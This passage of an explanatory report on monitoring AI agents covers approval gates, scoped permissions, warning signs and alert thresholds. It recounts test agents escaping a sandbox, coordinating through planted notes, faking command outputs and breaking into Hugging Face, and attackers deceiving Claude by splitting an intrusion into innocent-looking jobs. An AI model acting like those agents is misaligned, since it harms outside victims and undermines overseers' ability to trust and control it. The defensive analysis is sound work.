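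These sequences didn't involve a language model. The demonstration that did consisted of only four runs with Llama 3.2 3B, a model far smaller than those that power commercial agents. One run was safe, and in the others the approval was missing, the approval was stale or the report contained a secret. The monitor made the intended decision each time. The software also offered the model only actions that made sense at that point in the work. The runs therefore show that the parts work together, but not how often a capable agent would break the rule or get around it.

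Another of Ferrando's experiments shows why the words "for this export" matter. The agent needed approval for the incident it was reporting on. When the monitor had data on which incident each event belonged to, it blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When he removed that data, the monitor allowed a report on one incident based on an approval for another. When the monitor received the reports but not the approvals, it blocked both safe reports.

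The record of an approval has to come from a system the agent can't write to, because the agent's claim that somebody approved an action isn't evidence that they did. A refusal also shouldn't block the rest of the run. Ferrando's monitor records a blocked attempt but evaluates the next request independently, so the agent can ask for the missing approval and try again.

Ferrando proves that such a gate prevents every forbidden action if all actions pass through it, it handles them one at a time, it correctly rejects each forbidden one, and it blocks the action if the monitor fails. In the refund case, the hardest condition to meet would be getting every action to pass through the gate. If the gate covers the company's export tool but the agent can also upload files with a script, the proof doesn't apply to the script.

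### Task-limited permissions at Microsoft and in Singapore

Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, classes agents with employees as insiders, who have legitimate access but may misuse it or make mistakes. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026), Microsoft's new Dynamic Permissions give an agent only the authority that an approved task needs. The permissions can shrink when the task changes, and they expire when it ends. The agent can't gain authority that its user lacks, and an organisation can require a person's verified approval for actions with a larger impact.

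*How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026), dated 17 November 2026, lists separation-of-duties rules among the parts of the preview feature. These rules stop one account from holding powers that are dangerous in combination, such as creating a supplier and paying its invoices. In December, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of temporary access to roles inside applications, as an alternative to permanent access.

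In the refund leak, Dynamic Permissions could give the agent less access than the manager has, which would help if the agent misread her request or followed a planted instruction. It would do less against a manager who wants to steal the records, because she would keep her own access and could export the table herself.

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework with banks and technology companies for AI agents in finance. The Business Times' *新加坡金融管理局 (金管局) 携手金融业者为人工智能代理制定安全保障措施* describes the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime framework, or SAFR, as a set of checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed action before it runs. They are meant to keep the agent within the mandate, policies and risk limits the institution set beforehand. Participants include the bank OCBC, Visa and Mastercard.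 Companies have applied the framework to payments, customer service and treasury operations.

SAFR is an industry white paper rather than a regulation, and its checkpoints are similar to the gates that defenders of action-by-action review want. They differ in the standard they apply. Checking a payment against a preset mandate doesn't require guessing whether the customer would have agreed.

### A precedent from the stock market

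Long before language models could use tools, stock markets had to control software that acts faster than people can follow. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to have systems that reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The checks run before an order reaches the exchange, and the broker generally must control them itself rather than leave them to its customers.

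The rule was in force on 1 August 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight had installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new orders accidentally switched on, and the counter that should have stopped it no longer worked. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades and left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

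Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions built up, but it hadn't connected that limit to an automatic control. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about one second. No supervisor could have reacted in that time, but a program that rejected further orders could have prevented most of the loss. In 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule.

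This is good evidence for automatic caps on fast systems, and a warning that a limit in a policy document does nothing by itself. SC Media's commentary makes a similar point about brokers whose servers accept orders above the limit shown on the customer's screen.

A broker can add up its exposure in dollars across every stock it trades, but an agent's work has no such common unit, which weakens the comparison. One stolen administrator password can do more harm than 100,000 stolen records that contain nothing sensitive. A company would therefore need several caps, and some dangerous actions would still be too small to exceed any of them.

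### Tasks that nobody can list beforehand

The main objection to fixed limits is that people use agents for work they can't fully describe. If the manager asks why refunds doubled last quarter, the answer may be in the shipping data, the product catalogue or the payment system. An agent with a narrow list of permissions gets stuck, but a list wide enough for any possible answer would let it reach almost everything again.

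One reply is to give the agent narrow access at first and let it ask for more. Each request, such as one for access to the shipping data, then becomes a review point. These requests should be rarer than tool calls, and they are easier to judge than a line of code. This brings back a human or automated reviewer, with the weaknesses shown in the earlier evidence, but that reviewer has far fewer decisions to make.

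Developers can also find out what permissions a task needs by running it. Clubic explains that Microsoft's containers have a permissive mode, which allows actions outside the rules and records them, and a learning mode, which blocks those actions and records the attempts. The permissive log needs careful reading, because if the agent searched for credentials during the trial, a developer who turns the whole log into permissions will have authorised step 4.

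An open-ended task rarely needs every kind of action to be open-ended. An investigation of refunds may require reading widely, but it doesn't require sending files to strangers or changing account permissions. The company can leave reading fairly free and set fixed limits on exports, deletions and new access. These limits wouldn't protect the privacy of the records the agent reads, but they would have stopped the archive from leaving.

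### Keeping the limits up to date

Limits also need updating. In his letter to The Business Times, Wei You Pan points out that agents act much faster than people change the policies governing them. When he asked an executive at a large international bank whether the bank could adjust an agent's mandate while the agent was working, the executive called the question difficult and said it needed more analysis.

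Expiry dates remove part of this work, because nobody has to remember to withdraw a permission that lasts an hour. Software can also look for permissions that no longer match the plan. Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* describes a Microsoft feature that reports daily on excessive and missing access rights. These reports compare the access that people or programs have with the access an administrator intended, so they can't show that the intention is out of date. If the company moves its customer records to a new table and nobody updates the definition of customer data, the ten-minute rule will allow every export from that table.

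The remaining objection is that people widen limits that get in their way, as the developers who allowed every Python command did. Supporters reply that the person in a hurry shouldn't be able to widen them. Clubic reports that administrators will soon be able to impose their own restrictions on some of Microsoft's containers, whatever permissions the developer has chosen.

That keeps one employee from removing the limit for convenience, but she then has to wait for an administrator when the limit is wrong. If the wait is long, she may give the agent her own password or export the records by hand. An organisation that sets strict limits therefore needs a quick way to grant legitimate exceptions, preferably ones that cover a single task and then expire.

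## Which signs show a data request turning into an intrusion

A reviewer or monitor can step in only if something about the run looks wrong, and anyone setting a fixed limit has to define "wrong" in advance. Two intrusions show how well pace, scope and intent work as warnings. In 2025, spies used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into another company without being asked to.

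### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

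The operators chose a target and told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing the target's defences. Software built around Claude Code then divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a credential worked, and gave them to subagents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the plan and the results, so Claude could carry out its part without seeing the jobs' combined purpose.

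Claude first surveyed the target's systems, looked for a weakness and reported what it found. After an operator approved the break-in, Claude collected credentials, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. It then searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to the spies, and an operator decided what to take. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign.

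The attackers had their own review points, where a person approved the break-in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data. Supporters of human approval would most want a person at these steps, but the approval didn't protect the victims because it came from the attackers.

At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. Anthropic treats this pace as proof that the model was working by itself and not advising somebody at a keyboard. That conclusion is reasonable, but the pace is weak evidence of whether anyone had authorised the work, because a legitimate coding agent can also run several searches at once. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but doesn't say which measurement triggered the alert.

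Scope was more informative, but only to someone who could see many jobs together. Security testers scan networks every day, but it is harder to explain why one customer's agents would scan unrelated organisations in several countries, then log in with credentials they found there and copy the data. But a large testing firm could have 30 clients, so the number of targets alone doesn't prove an intrusion. A monitor would also have had to connect several accounts, which Anthropic identified and banned over the ten days it spent mapping the operation.

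A reviewer who compared the work with the request would have learned little, because the operators had described the attack as a security test, which involves many of the same actions. The reviewer would have needed to know whether the targets had agreed to be tested.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude. Its report doesn't include the victims' names or the campaign's start date, so readers can't work out how long the attackers went unnoticed. It also contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that help other defenders look for the same intruder.

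Security researchers criticised that omission within days. Kevin Beaumont argued that existing detection tools would probably catch the open-source programs the group had used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic partly supports him, reporting that Claude often overstated its findings and claimed to have credentials that didn't work.

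The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to check because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of tactical work. Anthropic says the figure comes from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests. It also corrected the speed given in its blog post from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second, so a monitor set to the original rate would have missed the attack.

These doubts matter less for the lesson about intent, because the operators got Claude to help by lying about who they were, however much of the work it did. But Anthropic is the only source for the account of the late detection, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its model is capable and that its monitoring works.

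### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The second case is much better documented. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. The company had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could install software from an internal package server that OpenAI hosted for this purpose.

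The agents used that server to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report with a dated log of events, including earlier ones from training.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet through the package server, then began leaving each other notes on it | The report mentions no reaction |
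| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server and probed the internal network | An alert on 27 June led responders to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | After an alert on 5 July, responders found the break-in and rebuilt the server, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
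| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | The report lists no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, moved between its systems and copied private data and source code | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
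| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests, and a day later it connected them to Hugging Face |

Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research carried out an outside investigation, for which OpenAI provided free computing credits but no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the July message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but relied heavily on AI to analyse them. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so the history of the alerts comes from OpenAI.

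### Why the warnings didn't stop the agents

OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet more than six weeks before the breach, but the company doesn't say what they did with that information. The delay may have affected more than one test. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, Willison (2026) dates the start of training for a "highly persistent" model to 11 June. That model could use the same package server and read the messages left by earlier agents. An intervention in May might have kept it from learning the same behavior.

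The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, was the best chance to stop the agents. A port sweep, in which a program checks machines for open connections, triggered the alert. The responders worked out that agents from an ExploitGym test were exchanging messages through the package server and using it to reach other parts of the network, but the test continued.

OpenAI doesn't explain that decision. The staff may have thought the network scan was part of the exercise, since ExploitGym is a hacking test. If so, they made the same mistake that Anthropic found in auto mode's reviewer, which sometimes treats a related approval as consent. The agents had permission to attack their assigned targets, but not the package server.

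The 5 July alert came nine days after the agents gained administrator rights, and only after their traffic had made the server fail. This time the responders acted quickly, but they dealt only with the compromised server, blocking the flaws the agents had used and removing a shared credential. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident detection and response didn't know about the message board or what it meant, although other staff had already seen it twice. The tests resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight the agents were on the internet again.

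OpenAI's log then shows no alert until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Even that alert concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI discovered the connection to the attack on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner, but it also had trouble with weak signals. According to the training organisation SANS, none of the early probes was serious enough on its own to be escalated. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorted the company's security data and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. The attackers moved through its internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches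 a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this didn't reliably happen before.

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of many more agents. It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but the company improved its detection after studying this incident and doesn't report how often the monitor raises false alarms. The warning would also have been much shorter than the two weeks the 27 June alert provided. OpenAI has therefore also changed its response to alarms. If its teams can't quickly establish that an alarm is false, they are now expected to pause the activity rather than let it continue by default.

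### Pace, scope and intent in the July attack

The pace of actions would have been a poor guide to the most damaging steps. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from about 17,600 actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals. I combine them with events from OpenAI's log.

| July 2026 | Recovered actions | Main event that day |
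|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Agents set up a base on an outside cloud service |
| 10 | 1,135 | They found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 | 7,677 | They obtained Hugging Face's secrets and ran commands on its systems |
| 12 | 3,892 | They gained further access and took more credentials |
| 13 | 1,130 | They downloaded source code |

According to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company rebuilt the agents' actions from their logs on an outside code sandbox. Activity fell by 70% on the day the agents found the credentials. It was lowest on the day they downloaded the source code, although the record for that day ends in the early afternoon. Activity peaked on 11 July, but the first secrets had leaked before five that morning. Even the peak averages only about five actions per minute, though there may have been much faster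 bursts and the log is incomplete.

Dividing the work also makes each agent look slow. If 700 agents had shared the recovered actions from 11 July equally, each would have taken 11 that day. A speed limit on individual agents would have had no effect, but a limit on their combined activity might have had one.

The scope signals came earlier and were easier to interpret. Agents had been writing files to the package server since 20 April, nearly three months before the breach. The shared credential allowed this, so it didn't break an access rule, but the agents' tasks only required installing software from the server. Reaching the internet, creating administrator accounts and using other people's credentials were even clearer departures from what the tasks required, and software could have recorded each as a yes or no.

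SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly recommends watching credentials and machine accounts, because the agents relied mostly on exposed credentials once they could run commands. The Cloud Security Alliance lists other signs of an AI-driven attack, including parallel execution, repeated actions and routes that a person wouldn't take. These signs help a company tell an AI intruder from a human one, but they are less useful for telling an intruder from the company's own agents, which may behave the same way.

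The agents' written reasoning showed their intent unusually clearly, so a monitor reading it wouldn't have had to guess the purpose of each command. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. According to the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong, one agent refused after concluding that the activity was malicious.

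The rest of the transcript was less reliable. The agents found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, though the examples they saw were small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders or monitors. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different attempts or logs. Either way, a company is safer comparing the transcript with records from the network and the systems the agent contacts.

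The investigators disagree about the agents' exact goal, even with the reasoning available. Hugging Face, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test and says the agents had inferred that the company might host the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to learn how the test was scored, because many agents were already convinced that their tasks were impossible. A reviewer wouldn't have needed to settle this, since neither goal gave the agents permission to enter Hugging Face's systems.

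Another sign, which came before any breach of scope, was that an agent was stuck. Stuck agents seem more likely to look for a forbidden route. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The first attempt to attack the package server, in May, also came from an agent whose task required a file it couldn't reach.

However, being stuck is too common to justify stopping an agent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and only about 1,200 joined the message board. If the agents were spread evenly across the tasks, most of the agents with an unsolved task did not join. Repeated failure is a good reason to watch an agent more closely, or to let it report that it can't finish.

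### The refund leak, signal by signal

The refund example shows where these signals would appear in an ordinary company.

| Step | Pace | Scope | Intent | Steps left before the leak | Review that could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Query the ticket table | Normal | Within the task | Fits the request | 7 | None needed |
| 2. Read the attachments | Slightly higher | Within the task, but the text comes from outsiders | Fits the request | 6 | A scan for planted instructions |
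| 3. Query the full customer table | Jump in records read | Wider than the task seems to need | Unclear | 5 | A fixed limit on the account, or a person who knows what the summary needs |
| 4. Search files for credentials | Normal | New and sensitive files | Doubtful | 4 | An automated reviewer, if the search reaches it |
| 5. Log in to a second system | Normal | New system and somebody else's account | Outside the request | 3 | A gate that checks whose credential it is |
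| 6. List what is there | Perhaps a short burst | Still in the second system | Outside the request | 2 | A monitor of the whole sequence |
| 7. Copy 200,000 records | Large jump | Bulk copy of customer data | Outside the request | 1 | A cap on total records, or the sequence monitor |
| 8. Send the archive out | A single call | Unknown outside address | Outside the request | 0 | A gate with a list of permitted destinations |

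The pace changes clearly at steps 3 and 7. It doesn't change noticeably at step 5, where the agent enters a system it has no legitimate reason to access, because logging in takes one call. Sending the archive also takes one call. A monitor that measured only calls per minute could miss even step 3, since one query can return the whole table.

Scope first changes at step 3, five steps before the leak. But the summary may need some of that data, so stopping every query of this kind would block useful work. The evidence is much stronger at step 5, because a summary of complaints doesn't require another program's login. At that point, no data has left the company. If only one of these steps could have a gate, step 5 would be the best place for it.

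Step 4 is harder to handle. The credential search is an early warning, but text searches may run without review, as they do under auto mode's rules. A company could require review for searches of files that hold credentials, or let the search run and require a check before the agent uses anything it finds. The second option interrupts less work, but it depends on every login passing through the check.

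### An authorised migration that looks the same

Suppose the company is moving its customer database to a new server. The database's owner has approved a written change order that names both servers, the account the agent should use and its permitted hours. The agent reads the account's credential from a configuration file, logs in to the new server, lists its tables and copies 200,000 records.

A rule that flags credential reading, entry into a second system and bulk copying would flag this run along with the refund leak.

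| Signal | Refund leak | Authorised migration | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of copying | High | High, possibly higher | No |
| Records copied | 200,000 | 200,000 | No |
| Reads a credential from a file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enters a second system | Yes | Yes | No |
| Account behind the credential | Belongs to another program | Issued for this migration | Yes |
| Authorisation | A request for a summary | An order naming both servers | Yes |
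| Destination | Unknown outside address | The new company server | Yes |

The upper rows describe what the agent did. To fill in the lower rows, the monitor also needs information on who owns the account, what the order allows and who controls the destination.

The same problem affected OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI says its production filters would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe. But ExploitGym tasks require agents to exploit software, so such filters would probably also flag an agent that attacked only its assigned target. OpenAI's preliminary tests of Auto-review are more relevant. In each run tested, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI does not say how many authorised exploits it would also have flagged.

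Authorisation works as a signal only if somebody records it accurately. If the database's owner approved the migration in a conversation and never wrote the order, the monitor would stop legitimate work. If the order just said "move customer data", it could authorise copying the data almost anywhere.

The destination of the data can also be misleading. During the July attack, agents put some of the stolen data in public datasets on Hugging Face and used a leaked customer account to store files with another provider. Many companies allow their staff to use services like these, so a monitor that checked only the service would have classed the destination as normal. It also needs to check which account receives the data. That check could catch the migration agent sending a second copy of the records to an unknown account, even if the first copy went to the right server.

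### Slow chains and false authority

An agent that copies 500 customer records a day can collect 200,000 in 400 days without ever reaching a limit of 5,000 records a day. On any one day, its pace looks like that of a support agent answering customers.

A running total across all sessions would eventually catch this agent, but a scope check could catch it on the first day. If the refund task doesn't require the second system, reading one record there is as far outside the task as reading all of them. An alarm based on volume can come very late. OpenAI's agents misused the package server for more than seven weeks before their traffic caused it to fail.

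A false claim of authority defeats a different check. Suppose the refund manager is a thief and tells the agent that the company is moving its customer records to a new supplier, that the security team has approved the transfer and that the outside address belongs to the supplier. Steps 7 and 8 now fit the request, so a sequence monitor that relies on her description doesn't flag them. If the agent asks her for approval, she gives it. The GTG-1002 operators did essentially the same thing when they described their attack as a security test.

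Safeguards can also mistakenly block legitimate defenders. When Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the material contained real attack commands. They had to use a model on their own computers instead. The spies, by contrast, had got help by falsely claiming to defend a network. The two cases involved different requests, and Hugging Face doesn't name the models it tried, so they don't show that any one safeguard makes both mistakes. They do show that a user's description proves little when attackers and defenders work with the same material.

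The evidence has to come from someone other than the person making the request. In the refund case, the monitor could look for an order from the owner of the second system and check whether the company has registered the supplier's address. For a security test, the provider could ask the target organisation to confirm that it agreed, which the GTG-1002 operators would have struggled to get any of their targets to do.

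## Where to set the thresholds

A company has to decide how strong each warning sign must be before the software holds an action. A lower threshold prevents more harm but interrupts more legitimate work. The right setting depends mainly on how bad each kind of mistake is and how rare dangerous actions are.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being harmful. If the software holds a harmless action, the company loses *c*. If it lets a harmful action through, the company loses *L*. Holding therefore costs (1 − *p*) × *c* on average, and allowing costs *p* × *L*. Holding is cheaper when

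$$p > \frac{c}{c + L}$$

This applies a general principle from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose a needless hold costs $2, which is two minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, and a leak costs $20,000. The software should then hold any action whose probability of causing a leak is above 2/20,002, or about 1 in 10,000. That includes an action that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

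Many classifiers use a cut-off of 0.5 unless someone changes it. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, says this default is probably not the best choice for a given task. Under the cost rule, 0.5 is right only when holding a harmless action is as bad as letting a harmful one through.

The threshold should be higher for reversible actions. If an agent wrongly edits a file and restoring it costs $50, the threshold is 2/52, or about 1 in 26. This assumes somebody notices the mistake in time. If 5% of wrong edits go unnoticed until the backup has expired, and each of those costs $20,000, the average loss is about $1,050 and the threshold falls to roughly 1 in 525. In the refund leak, the company can delete the archive from step 7, but it can't recall the copy the agent sends out at step 8.

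The loss can also vary within one kind of action. In scikit-learn's example of credit card fraud, the loss depends on the amount of each transaction. A company that values a leaked customer record at ten cents would put the loss at $20,000 for the whole archive and $20 for an export of 200 records. The threshold for the small export would then be about 9%. The company would have to count all the task's exports together, or the agent could send the archive in a thousand small pieces.

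The formula assumes that a hold always prevents the harm. If the software passes the action to a person who refuses only 13.6% of dangerous commands, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, a hold prevents $2,720 of the $20,000 loss on average. The threshold rises to about 1 in 1,360, so a company with weak reviewers should send them fewer requests. Later checks also raise the threshold. If a gate at step 8 would stop 90% of the leaks that get past step 4, a hold at step 4 prevents only $2,000 of loss on average, and the threshold there is about 1 in 1,000.

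There appear to be no published estimates of *c* or *L* for agent actions, so a company has to estimate them from its own wages and past incidents. The formula treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $20 million the same as a certain loss of $20,000, but losing $20 million might bankrupt the company. A fixed limit protects against that better than a threshold on an estimated probability.

### Why most flags are false

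Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer has the error rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode in March. It blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of overeager ones. In 10,000 actions, it would flag about 40 harmless ones and have an 83% chance of catching the dangerous one, so about 2% of its flags would be for dangerous actions.

The share of flags that are real is the reviewer's precision. If π is the share of actions that are dangerous,

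$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{share of dangerous actions caught}}{\pi \times \text{share of dangerous actions caught} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, since there appears to be no published rate of dangerous actions in ordinary business use. Test sets are a poor guide to that rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven published evaluations, in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

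They then calculated how several detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One simple detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it gave an attacked session a higher score than a harmless one 87.9% of the time. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, it would flag 203 sessions in every 1,000, and only 7.6% of those flagged would contain attacks. If 0.1% of sessions contained attacks, only 0.4% of those flagged would.

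Precision also depends on the kind of harmless work the agents do. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A company whose agents often migrate databases should therefore expect more false flags than one whose agents answer customers.

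Ordinary security teams already deal with many alerts and few real attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how teams silence noisy alerts, cites measurements from a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation.

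A threshold can be high enough even when its precision is only 2%. In the example with 41 flags, the company pays for about 48 needless holds for each dangerous action it stops. Those holds cost $96, while stopping the action prevents a loss of $20,000. Under the cost rule, an even stricter reviewer, such as auto mode's fast stage alone, may be better.

| Per 10,000 actions, one of them dangerous | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
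|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 850 | 40 |
| Cost at $2 each | $1,700 | $80 |
| Chance of missing the dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Expected loss at $20,000 | $1,320 | $3,400 |
| Total | $3,020 | $3,480 |

With these figures, the fast stage alone is slightly cheaper. Using both stages would be cheaper if the loss were less than about $15,600. The comparison is very uncertain because Anthropic measured the misses on 52 real cases, and the two settings differed by about five cases. The comparison also leaves out that people become less attentive when they have to handle 850 blocks instead of 40.

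### False alarms over a whole session

A small error rate per action adds up over a long session. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 500 reviewed actions is

$$1 - 0.996^{500} \approx 87\%$$

Sessions average two false blocks, which is tolerable in auto mode because the agent can usually carry on after a block. If every false block ended the session, few long tasks would finish.

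In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so fewer sessions contain one than the formula predicts. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) for predicting when an agent would give a secret to another agent. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, 69% of episodes would have contained at least one flag if false alarms were independent. The actual figure was 59%, which is still far too many if each flag stops the agent.

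Gusto found a block in only about 10% of its sessions. This doesn't contradict the 87%, because many of those sessions may have been short. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with about 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of a false block.

A company can avoid this problem by setting the threshold for whole sessions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) records the highest score in each healthy run and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those scores exceed it. If a company wants false alarms in no more than 5% of its 500-action sessions, the reviewer can wrongly flag only about 1 action in 10,000, one-fortieth of auto mode's rate.

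### A cap and a running sum for pace

The simplest threshold for pace is a fixed cap. Suppose the refund agent normally makes 20 calls a minute and the company sets a cap of 100. If the agent speeds up to 80 and stays there, it is working at four times its usual pace, but the cap never triggers.

A cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up smaller excesses. Each minute, the software updates a running sum *S*:

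$$S = \max(0,\; S + x - k)$$

Here *x* is the number of calls in that minute and *k* is an allowance somewhat above the normal pace. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. With *k* = 30 and *h* = 100, the change from 20 to 80 looks like this:

| Minute | Calls | Calls minus 30 | Running sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −10 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 20 | −10 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 80 | +50 | 50 | No |
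| 4 | 80 | +50 | 100 | No |
| 5 | 80 | +50 | 150 | Yes |

The alarm comes in the third minute, after 240 calls at the new pace. A smaller increase takes longer to detect. An agent that makes 35 calls a minute adds only 5 to the sum each minute, so the alarm comes in minute 21.

An agent that makes a steady 25 calls a minute passes both checks, although it makes 36,000 calls a day. Lowering *k* to 22 would catch it in 34 minutes, but ordinary variation around 20 would then also push the sum up and cause more false alarms. The cap is useful for short bursts, because a single minute with 120 calls exceeds it but raises the sum only to 90. The company should also run the same calculation on records read.

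Raising the threshold *h* reduces false alarms but delays detection, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms within a set limit on data where nothing has changed. This is practical for a company with many ordinary runs and few recorded intrusions.

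*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that every detector with a given false-alarm rate has a minimum delay, and that Page's method approaches that minimum under the theory's assumptions. The paper also tested a version of the method that monitors a model's text for the point where the model starts making things up. In the cases it caught, the alarm came after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate.

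Nobody appears to have published results for this alarm applied to calls per minute in agents that exceed their authority. The closest work is Dubey's monitor, which keeps a cumulative sum for several measurements of an agent's run but is meant mainly to detect failures such as loops and repeated tool errors. It caught many abrupt changes of goal but missed slow ones.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on groups of interacting agents, describes a method that continuously updates the threshold *h* to hold the false-alarm rate at a chosen level. This saves work when the normal pace changes for good reasons, but an intruder who speeds up gradually might shift the threshold too. Companies that use this method should also keep a fixed cap on the total.

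### First use as a threshold for scope

For scope, the threshold can often be a single event, such as the agent's first use of a credential. Yu and colleagues' detector for agents includes similar flags for email recipients and file paths that did not appear in harmless training runs.

Their design has two thresholds. The software runs an action that scores below the lower threshold and blocks one that scores above the upper threshold. If the score falls between them, the software can turn off powerful tools, ask for confirmation or send the action to a stronger reviewer. The refund task could use the following settings.

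| First time the agent does this | Response |
|---|---|
| Reads a file of tickets | Allow and record |
| Reads customer data | Allow, but turn off outside transfers until a reviewer has checked the need |
| Contacts a system that isn't on the task's list | Hold for an automated reviewer |
| Uses a credential issued to another account | Hold for the owner of that account |
| Sends customer data to a new recipient | Block unless somebody has approved this export |

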